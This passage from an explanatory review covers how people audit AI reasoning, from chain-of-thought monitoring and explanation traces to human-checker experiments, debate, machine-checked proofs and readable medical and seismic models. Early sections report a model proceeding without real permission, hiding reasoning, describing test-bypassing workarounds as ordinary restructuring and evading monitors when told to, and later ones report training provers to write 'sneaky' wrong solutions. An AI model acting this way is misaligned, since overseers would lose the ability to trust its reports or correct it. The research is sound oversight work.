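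A model's written reasoning can also help a monitor interpret its actions. In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An observer could not have told from the actions alone whether Astra had mistaken those messages for permission, but in some cases its chain of thought showed that it had recognised them as automated.

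A monitor can have the relevant text and still misjudge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used a jury of three language models to check a smaller model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. They gave the jury the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and the correct answer, and had it label each of 59 analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human labels 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Across analyses by this model and two others, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

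One of these analyses claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. This flaw could not occur, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human experts rejected it. The experts' labels agreed moderately well overall, so the materials were enough for people to judge reasonably consistently. Readers of an explanation trace would be open to the same error as the jury if they could not recognise a false statement.

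A monitor can also succeed without relying on the chain of thought. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues planted hints from authority figures, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result does not show that the chain of thought helped.

### How training affects the text

If training penalises a model for mentioning cheating in its chain of thought, the model can reduce the penalty by cheating less or by mentioning it less. In the title of a 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues warn of "the risks of promoting obfuscation" this way. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, a similar penalty on answers led the model to hide its aim without giving it up.

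Training that grades only the answers may also make the text less informative, because it doesn't reward the model for explaining how it found them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that obfuscation "learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks". Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, the models' chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

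OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant extent. It attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely disappeared when it compared long chains of thought of equal length.

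The gap remained in other tests. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of that opinion. Hint tests look for the same omission. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described its own as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate.

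In some tests, Astra's final answers were more informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. They cited the patient's opinion more often, so monitors that read only the answers did better with Astra. But monitors that saw everything still generally did worse with it.

OpenAI also tested how well models could follow instructions about their own chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra was asked for the name of an official and told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. Nothing in that text could have produced the answer, so the network must have found it without writing its reasoning down.

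This ability could help a model evade monitors, and Astra sometimes evaded them when testers told it to. However, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. A chain of thought is therefore likely to be most informative on tasks that a model cannot complete without writing out its reasoning.

Models are learning to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) compared models answering without a chain of thought with people doing the same tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes, and this task length had doubled roughly every year for six years. Gould and Ward's median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that Astra may have increased it about tenfold. If that increase is relative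 to GPT-5.5 and the two measurements are comparable, Astra has already passed the 2030 forecast.

Changes to a model's architecture could speed up the decline in monitorability. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once and so does more calculation before each token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but says the decline in monitorability shows the importance of auditing techniques that do not depend on the chain of thought.

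### How an explanation trace differs

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the Explainer's proposals as analogous to chains of thought, but made of separate statements whose truth the Predictor evaluates. The right-hand column of this table describes LawZero's design, not test results:

| | Chain of thought | Explanation trace |
|---|---|---|
| What training favours | Text that leads to correct or highly rated answers | Statements that help explain the data, and probabilities close to the posterior |
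| Probability for each statement | None, though the text may express doubt | One from the Predictor |
| How the answer depends on it | The network reads the question and the text, and nothing fixes how much the text counts | In the slower mode, the answer is an average of estimates that take the listed statements as true or false |
| What can bypass it | Anything in the question, and any calculation the network can do without writing | Anything in the question that affects the Predictor's estimates, and every answer given in a single pass |

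The difference in training matters most when a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Reinforcement learning that grades only the answer also rewards every step that led to it, including false ones. LawZero's training would penalise the Predictor for giving a false statement too high a probability, even if the final answer was right. It would also exclude any reward for pleasing users, because such a reward could favour convincing explanations over accurate ones.

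A trace would give separate probabilities, so an auditor could check the arithmetic, as in the blog post example. A language model might write in its chain of thought that a compound "probably" resembles known poisons and is "therefore likely" to be toxic. The auditor can't tell from these words whether the conclusion is stronger than the premise justifies.

Even so, a trace can fail a hint test. Suppose it lists only "the compound resembles known poisons", with a probability of 0.6. If the Predictor gives toxicity a probability of 0.7 when this is true and 0.2 when it is false, the answer is 0.50. Someone then adds to the question that a professor thinks the compound is toxic. The figures might change as follows:

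| | Resembles known poisons | Toxic if it does | Toxic if it does not | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| With the hint | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The arithmetic is correct in both rows, and the professor's opinion may be good evidence. But if the trace still lists only the resemblance, it omits what raised the answer from 0.50 to 0.65. To find the omission, an auditor would have to suspect the hint, ask the question without it, and compare the two rows. She could then see that the hint had changed the estimates of toxicity but not the estimate of resemblance, which a chain of thought would not show.

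Only a stricter design would close this route. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into computer code or logical rules, which a program runs to get the answer. As with world models written as code, the written code or rules fully determine the result. The method does not work for open-ended questions that no one can translate this way, such as whether a blogger has a motive to lie.

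The trace's role in producing the answer may also shrink as the Predictor improves. An exact Predictor would reach the same answer with any list of statements, because exact probabilities obey the law of total probability. In the earlier blog post example, the correct probability of toxicity was 0.48. If the Explainer had listed "it rained in Oslo yesterday" instead of the author's motive, an exact Predictor would have given 0.48 whether or not it had rained, so the average would still have been 0.48. The slower mode therefore improves an answer only to the extent that the Predictor's single-pass estimates are wrong.

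Chain of thought has a similar weakness, since it becomes less informative as models can do more without it. But even a trace that had no effect on the answer could remain useful as a set of claims to test, though not as a record of how the network reached its answer. The auditor could still check whether the author had a motive, and see that the rain was irrelevant because the probability of toxicity was the same with or without it.

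### What only an experiment could show

Building the system as specified would give the trace some of its advantages, such as the separate probabilities and the checkable average. It would also make estimates repeatable, so if a single-pass answer changed after someone removed a hint, the change could not be due to chance. In the slower mode, the auditor would have to allow for variation from the random draws, or hold them fixed.

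The design does not determine how often the Explainer would list the influences that matter. In training, the Explainer might learn to propose the professor's opinion whenever that opinion affected the answer, because this helped the Predictor. It might equally learn to leave the opinion out if the Predictor already accounted for it in a single pass.

The design also gives a reason to expect the Predictor to resist instructions like the one about thinking of something else, because contextualization would record such an instruction as something a person wrote, not as a command. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* makes this argument about text that tells a system to ignore its previous instructions, but leaves testing to future work.

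Researchers could begin to answer these questions without building the full system. LawZero does not plan to start Scientist AI from an existing language model, but according to the paper, further training such a model on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective could provide evidence about the design's advantages. Researchers could give this training to a copy of one of the 12 models Young tested, then ask both the original and the copy the 498 questions from Young's study, with the same six kinds of hints. For the original, they would count how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. For the retrained copy, they would count how often the trace listed a statement about the hint, and test whether changing that statement changed the answer.

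If hints again changed about 29% of the answers, each copy would provide about 860 cases, enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points. A clear improvement would be the first direct evidence that the trace is more complete than a chain of thought. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because the retrained copy might have kept behaviors from its original training that a Predictor trained from scratch would never learn.

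## Experiments on people who check models and explanations

Even if an explanation trace listed every influence on an answer, an audit would fail if the reader overlooked a false statement in the trace. Researchers have measured how well people find such faults, mostly by paying members of the public to work with simple models whose errors the researchers already knew. Readable explanations often did not help, and some made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

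### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model was a formula that anyone could work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

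The formula misprices unusual apartments. It prices one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The researchers invented this apartment to see who would correct the price.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same apartments. Some saw a formula with two or eight variables, some saw only the predicted prices, and some had no model. People who saw the two-variable formula understood the model, since they were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The published test statistics imply a gap of about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who saw only the prediction would correct the price by more than a random person who saw a formula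 about 55% of the time.

The gap grew to 0.34 standard deviations when 750 new participants did the task with prices cut to a tenth. It disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from how odd the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the price less than people who didn't, by about 0.37 standard deviations. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

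Given these results, an auditor could write down what she thinks should affect the answer before she opens the explanation trace, and a program could warn her when a case is unlike most of the training data. The participants were laypeople who received a flat fee however well they did, so experts might have missed less.

The researchers themselves saw from the formula that extra bathrooms would inflate the predicted price, and they successfully used this to design the test apartment. Their work resembled an audit of a whole system, with time to study the model and look for cases where it would fail. The participants' task was more like approving a guardrail's decisions one after another. Readability may therefore help more with auditing a whole system than with approving individual decisions.

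### Length and unfamiliar concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how the form of an explanation affects how long people take to use it. Participants read rules about which food or medicine suited an alien, so they could not rely on what they already knew. An invented example of a rule is "if it is snowing and the alien is tired, then fruit or grains". Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check whether a given recommendation followed from them, or work out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the recommendation.

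In experiments by Lage and colleagues, each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time, although the researchers had expected them to be faster.

Scientist AI's preference for short theories would favour new concepts with their own names, so newcomers might take longer to check its theories. Practice would probably reduce the delay, but the participants had only one session.

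None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions.

Accuracy did depend on the type of question, and people did worst when they had to work out the effect of a change. Across the six experiments, their odds of answering correctly were between 31% and 82% lower on these questions than when they had to predict a recommendation, though the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. An auditor asks the same type of question when she wonders whether an answer would change if one statement were removed. With Scientist AI, she could have the Predictor recalculate the answer instead of working it out in her head.

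### Explanations that persuade

Before 2020, several researchers reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that in these experiments the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. For example, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone identified them 87% of the time. People could have improved this much just by agreeing with the AI more often, and they would have done even better by always agreeing.

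Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the AI's judgement of a review or gave a short argument for its answer to a logic question.

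On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer 88%. The one-point difference could easily be due to chance, and explanations didn't significantly improve results on the other two tasks either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations led people to agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Its mistakes there may have been easy to see.

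Better explanations did not solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues wrote some of the explanations for the reviews themselves, and had the system also show the case for the other answer whenever its confidence was low. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. However, the participants who saw the explanations were not significantly more accurate. Auditors' belief that an explanation trace is useful would therefore be poor evidence that it helps them find errors.

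### Training models to write checkable solutions

The explanations in these experiments came from systems that nobody had trained to make their errors easy to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train language models to do this on primary school mathematics problems.

The researchers first trained a model solely to get the right answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

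Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Training rewards helpful solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and sneaky solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
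3. The verifier trains again from the start on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the process repeats.

Over successive rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before the training, and many more of them were correct. The prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

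The contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. If the result holds, training a model this way to deceive a small verifier also makes it better at deceiving people.

The relative size of the two models also mattered. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller, perhaps because a model that weak cannot check the solutions at all. People might likewise be unable to check the solutions of a system far more capable than they are.

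LawZero could not simply adopt this method for its Explainer. The training needs problems with known answers, which exist for arithmetic but rarely for questions about people's motives. It also rewards a model for convincing a checker, which LawZero wants to avoid. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a second model could rewrite finished reasoning in a form people can check, without changing the first model's training. A rewritten solution might be easier to check, but it would not show how the first model reached its answer. That is acceptable in mathematics, where a solution's validity does not depend on who wrote it, but the rewrite would not help an auditor looking for hidden aims.

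### Debate with human judges

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. The judge read three rounds of their arguments and then chose between two answers. For comparison, other judges heard from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

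| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Language model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate reduced the human judges' error rate to 12%, from 22% with a consultant. In the final tests with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements. The researchers had selected these judges from a group of 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their written reasons. The judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. In debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly.

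Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made language model judges more accurate, while a more persuasive consultant made them less accurate. Like the consultant, Scientist AI's Explainer would have no opponent, although LawZero doesn't intend to train it to persuade. A second system could examine each trace and argue that it omits something, such as the blogger's employer. But a system that tries to win arguments would need goals that LawZero wants to keep out of Scientist AI.

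Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript. This is mildly discouraging for LawZero's proposal that users keep asking for more detail, though a neutral Predictor might give more useful replies than an advocate.

Debate may work less well outside reading comprehension. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could have invented a different story to support the wrong answer. Scientist AI's dated records of who said what could provide the same check, but they would not show what a person meant. The debaters also knew more than the judges but were no better at reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues in which debates between people did not help judges who had little time.

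### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a world model contained ten million statements, and one person tried to read them all. A working year has about 2,000 hours. How long the reading takes depends on how long she needs for each statement:

| Time per statement | Comparable task | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | A quick reading | 14 |
| 17 seconds | Judging a beer or book review, in Bansal and colleagues' study | 24 |
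| 45 seconds | The limit for a mathematics solution, in Kirchner and colleagues' study | 63 |
| 60 seconds | Answering a law school admission question, in Bansal and colleagues' study | 83 |

A large company could afford this. At ten seconds a statement, a thousand reviewers would finish within a week.

Their mistakes would be a bigger problem. Suppose one statement in a thousand is faulty, 10,000 in all, and reviewers judge sound and faulty statements correctly 88% of the time, like the judges of the debates. They would find 8,800 faults and miss 1,200. They would also wrongly reject about 1.2 million sound statements, so fewer than 1% of the statements they flagged would be faulty. Second and third opinions would help only if the reviewers did not all make the same mistakes.

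Reading a random sample costs much less. If one statement in a thousand is faulty and the reader recognises every fault she sees, the chance that a sample of n statements contains none is

0.999ⁿ.

Her chance of finding no faults is 37% for 1,000 statements and 5% for 3,000. If she recognises only 88% of the faults, the chance for 3,000 statements rises to about 7%.

A sample is a good way to estimate how common faults are. A reader who never missed a fault and found none in 3,000 sampled statements could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand was faulty. Nearly 10,000 of the ten million statements could still be faulty.

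Sampling is a poor way to find one particular fault, just as it is for a rare hidden aim. If a single statement out of ten million would lead the system to approve a dangerous action, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 9.5 million statements. She would then have to recognise the fault, which might look harmless unless she knew which action it affected.

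Auditors could improve their chances of finding problems by choosing which statements to read. If a program selected the 100,000 statements that most influence estimates of harm, one person could read them at ten seconds each in about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. This would work well for finding ordinary errors, but it would be less reliable for finding a hidden aim that affected only unusual questions, because the program might not have tried those questions.

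Some faults also appear only when someone compares two statements. Ten million statements form about 50 trillion pairs, and at ten seconds a pair, people would need around 70 million working years to check them. Only a computer could compare them all, and only for relations it can test by fixed rules, such as whether one statement contradicts another.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians already write long proofs in formal languages such as Lean, so that a program can check by fixed rules that every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier steps. The program's accuracy doesn't fall as the proof gets longer, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why.

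This kind of checking had a large public test in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of related results from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI had warned of possible problems in results without a Lean proof.

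Lean catches a sign error that breaks a step in a proof, but it can miss a wrong definition. For example, someone might try to prove the unsolved conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly define "prime" to include every odd number. The proof would then take one line, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept it, since the conclusion follows from the definition.

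People therefore still have to read the definitions and the theorem statement to check that they mean what the manuscript claims. These may fill a page when the proof fills hundreds, so a machine check can greatly reduce how much people have to read. People also have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters, since Lean cannot establish either, as Techno-Science points out.

Understanding a proof takes additional work. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) distinguishes checking that a proof is valid from understanding the ideas that make it work. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about releasing the manuscripts, and the article reports their view that arguments produced by machines still require human understanding, collective checking and someone to take responsibility for them. The group has not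 endorsed the results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Without a Lean proof, people have to check every step themselves. International Business Times Australia says that expert review of a major result typically takes months or years. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 had no formal proof at release. Even at one month each, one specialist would need about 18 years to review them.

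Unlike the other audit methods in these experiments, machine-checked proof prevents a model with a hidden aim from getting an invalid step accepted, provided the checking program works. The aim might still affect which theorems the model proved or how it worded the definitions, so people would have to examine both for signs of it.

Part of an explanation trace could be checked the same way. A program could check the arithmetic in every answer Scientist AI gives and search its statements for contradictions. But unlike definitions, which a mathematician chooses, most premises in a trace are claims about the world, and no formal check can confirm them.

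## What inspection has found in explicit models in use

People who know a subject well can sometimes spot errors that no formal check would catch. In the mid-1990s, researchers found a dangerous error this way in a model of pneumonia risk. The error had arisen on its own, whereas most experiments on human checkers use planted errors.

### The asthma rule

Several institutions were testing whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Their models estimated each patient's risk of dying, so doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 on the ranking measure from the protein experiments, while logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics, scored 0.77.

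Another method in the project learned rules that anyone could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract by computer scientist Rich Caruana, recounts that the team asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real.

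*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if they stayed at home, but only 5% would die in intensive care. If hospitals send 95% of them to intensive care, about 6% die overall. If 11% of other pneumonia patients die, asthma appears to protect people. A hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would then send asthmatics home, and their death rate would rise towards 30%.

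The rule correctly predicted what happened under existing care, so testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. To find the error, a reader had to know what the model was for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that a model with this pattern suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

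### Why the team rejected the neural networks

Researchers could delete the asthma rule. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and they could correct it by changing the weight for asthma from negative to positive. Caruana and his colleagues were sure the neural networks had learned it too, although they do not report a direct test. They could have repaired the networks as well, for example by retraining them without the asthma variable. They decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks contained. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

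Someone who suspected a problem with asthma could have tested a network by entering the same patient with and without asthma. People who had no reason to suspect the problem found it by reading the rule. This is some of the most direct evidence from practice that a readable model helps people find errors.

The decision reduced accuracy. Given one patient who died and one who survived, logistic regression rated the survivor as higher risk 23% of the time on the first dataset, compared with 14% for the neural networks. Such mistakes could also send a high-risk patient home, so the readable model was not clearly safer on that dataset.

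### A more accurate readable model

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a more flexible model called a GA2M, which adds up a score for each variable and for some pairs of variables:

log odds of death = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The pneumonia model had 46 variables and ten pairs of variables. People can look at each variable's function, fᵢ, as a curve and each pair's function, fᵢⱼ, as a coloured map. The functions are measured in points of log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. One extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point.

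The researchers also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table shows ranking scores for both tasks. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small decision trees and are hard to read.

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves without pairs | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
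| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison does not include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the networks from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M.

The GA2M learned the asthma pattern again, and experts could remove or redraw that curve. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, perhaps for the same reason. Researchers on the original project had readable models too, but they had not recognised these two patterns as problems.

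Reading the curves also revealed oddities in the data. The predicted risk barely changed between heart rates of 40 and 120, and the researchers discovered that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Apparently, whoever prepared the data had entered every normal rate as zero. Other patterns could not be explained from the model alone, such as a jump in risk at age 67, which might reflect retirement, a change in health insurance or an accident of the data.

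Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations, and that some would change if researchers added or removed other variables. Scientist AI's theories are meant to describe causes as well. A theory that included "the patient received intensive care" as a variable could estimate what would happen to an asthmatic without that care. But the system would need either records of treatment or a correct inference that treatment was the hidden cause.

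### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should design interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She warns that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. Scientist AI's theories would be designed to be interpretable, but its inference network would not.

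Following her advice gives up little where a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one. The hospital results suggest that this can happen with tabular data, where every column already has a name and a meaning. They also show that the choice of readable model matters, since logistic regression fell behind and the GA2M did not. Using categories drawn up by people can also reduce accuracy. When Caruana and colleagues replaced exact measurements with medical experts' ranges, such as ages 64 to 68, the GA2M's score fell by about 0.01.

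The evidence is more mixed for images and text. Concept bottlenecks made networks less accurate on photographs of birds, and sparse language models needed far more computing power than ordinary ones.

### Too many terms to read

Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and displayed the six terms that added most to each one's risk, rather than trying to examine all 4,456 terms in the readmission model. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning to hospital, the leading terms showed 40 previous inpatient stays, including 19 in the past year.

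Those six terms added about 1.5 to the patient's log odds. Getting from the average risk of about 9% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.9, so the displayed terms accounted for less than a third of the difference. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and say that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to one patient. An expert could read that many for an important case, but probably not for every patient on a ward.

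The full list of terms is a faithful and complete account of the prediction, because the model just adds them up. But a busy doctor would see only a short extract from the list.

### A written model of earthquakes and explosions

The pneumonia models learned their curves and rules from patient records. NET-VISA instead starts from written physics and reasons from observations back to their causes, as Scientist AI is supposed to do. Arora, Russell and Sudderth, who describe the system in *NET-VISA* (2013), built it for the CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The CTBTO's data centre in Vienna looks for nuclear explosions among the world's earthquakes.

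About 120 seismic stations send the centre thousands of detections a day, and up to 90% of them are false. Software has to work out which detections came from the same event. The centre's older program missed nearly a third of the events in the range of interest, and about half of the events it reported were spurious, so a large team of analysts corrected its results.

NET-VISA scores each possible set of events X against the detections Y using the same rule as Scientist AI's posterior:

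P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) × P(Y | X).

The first factor describes how often events occur, where they occur, and how large they are. For example, the model assumes that events become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. The second factor describes how seismic waves travel and what the stations record. The expected arrival time of a wave is the time of the event plus a travel time from a standard model of the Earth. NET-VISA learns from past records how far the arrival times recorded at each station tend to differ from the expected ones.

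The model also counts a missing detection as evidence. If a proposed event would have had a 90% chance of triggering each of three stations, and none of them detected it, the event becomes 1,000 times less probable. The older kind of program considers only the stations that detected something, according to *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026). In that paper's dataset, experts rejected more than 58% of the events that software had formed automatically.

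### Checking NET-VISA by reading it

Someone can look for mistakes in these assumptions without running the program. For example, the formula for location gives more probability to places where earthquakes have happened before, which might make NET-VISA miss a nuclear explosion in a quiet region. But the formula also reserves 0.1% of the probability for an even spread over the whole Earth, so every place has at least a thousandth of the probability it would have if events were spread evenly.

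On a logarithmic scale, this lowers the score of an explosion in a quiet region by at most 6.9 points compared with an even spread. In an example from north of New Zealand, each of two clear detections added between 12 and 15 points. The detections of a well-recorded explosion should easily outweigh the penalty, but those of a faint one that few stations detected might not.

The same example shows how a written model can help explain a mistake. NET-VISA placed the event about 2 degrees (more than 200 kilometres) from the analysts' location. Its location scored 2.7 points higher than theirs, and 1.0 of those points came from the record of past earthquakes. A seismologist can see that contribution and decide whether relying on the record was reasonable.

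The model also treats events as equally likely at every depth down to 700 kilometres, which Arora and colleagues note is a disadvantage in regions known for deep earthquakes. In their test, NET-VISA found 17 of the 31 events deeper than 400 kilometres, while the older program found 20. The sample is too small to confirm the weakness, but a reader could have predicted the weakness from the formula.

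NET-VISA can't search every possible set of events. It starts by treating all detections as false, then proposes events, reassigns detections to them, adjusts the events' times and locations, and deletes events that explain too little. It outputs the best explanation it finds, without probabilities for the alternatives. Processing one week of data took about 4.5 days on a single processor core, and keeping up with the aftershocks of Japan's 2011 Tohoku earthquake required 160 cores.

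This search is easier to audit than Scientist AI's inference network would be, because anyone with the data can recalculate an event's score from the written model. They can confirm that one explanation scores higher than another, but not that the search found the best one.

### How well NET-VISA works

Analysts confirmed 832 events in a test week. NET-VISA found 88.5% of them, and the older program found 69.7%. NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events without reporting more false ones. The data centre ran its own three-month test with different matching rules. NET-VISA matched 6,814 of 7,898 confirmed events and the older program matched 5,921, so NET-VISA missed about 45% fewer.

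About half of the events NET-VISA reported in the three-month test had no match in the analysts' bulletin. Some such events may be real. Arora and colleagues checked a week of results against records from denser regional networks. NET-VISA had found 14.4% of the events those networks recorded in the continental United States, while the analysts' bulletin included 3.0%.

These tests measured the accuracy of results, not whether a seismologist could find a wrong assumption by reading the model. The equations alone may have been inconvenient to inspect. CTBTO's *Model Visualization for NET-VISA* (2013) describes a web tool, then under development, meant to make "peeking into" the model simple and intuitive.

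Adoption has been slow. The project began in 2009, and CTBTO (2026) reports that one of its working groups approved NET-VISA's bulletin in 2025 as the new starting point for the analysts' review. Under this plan, analysts can still compare the program's events with the recorded signals.

### A hand-written store of common sense

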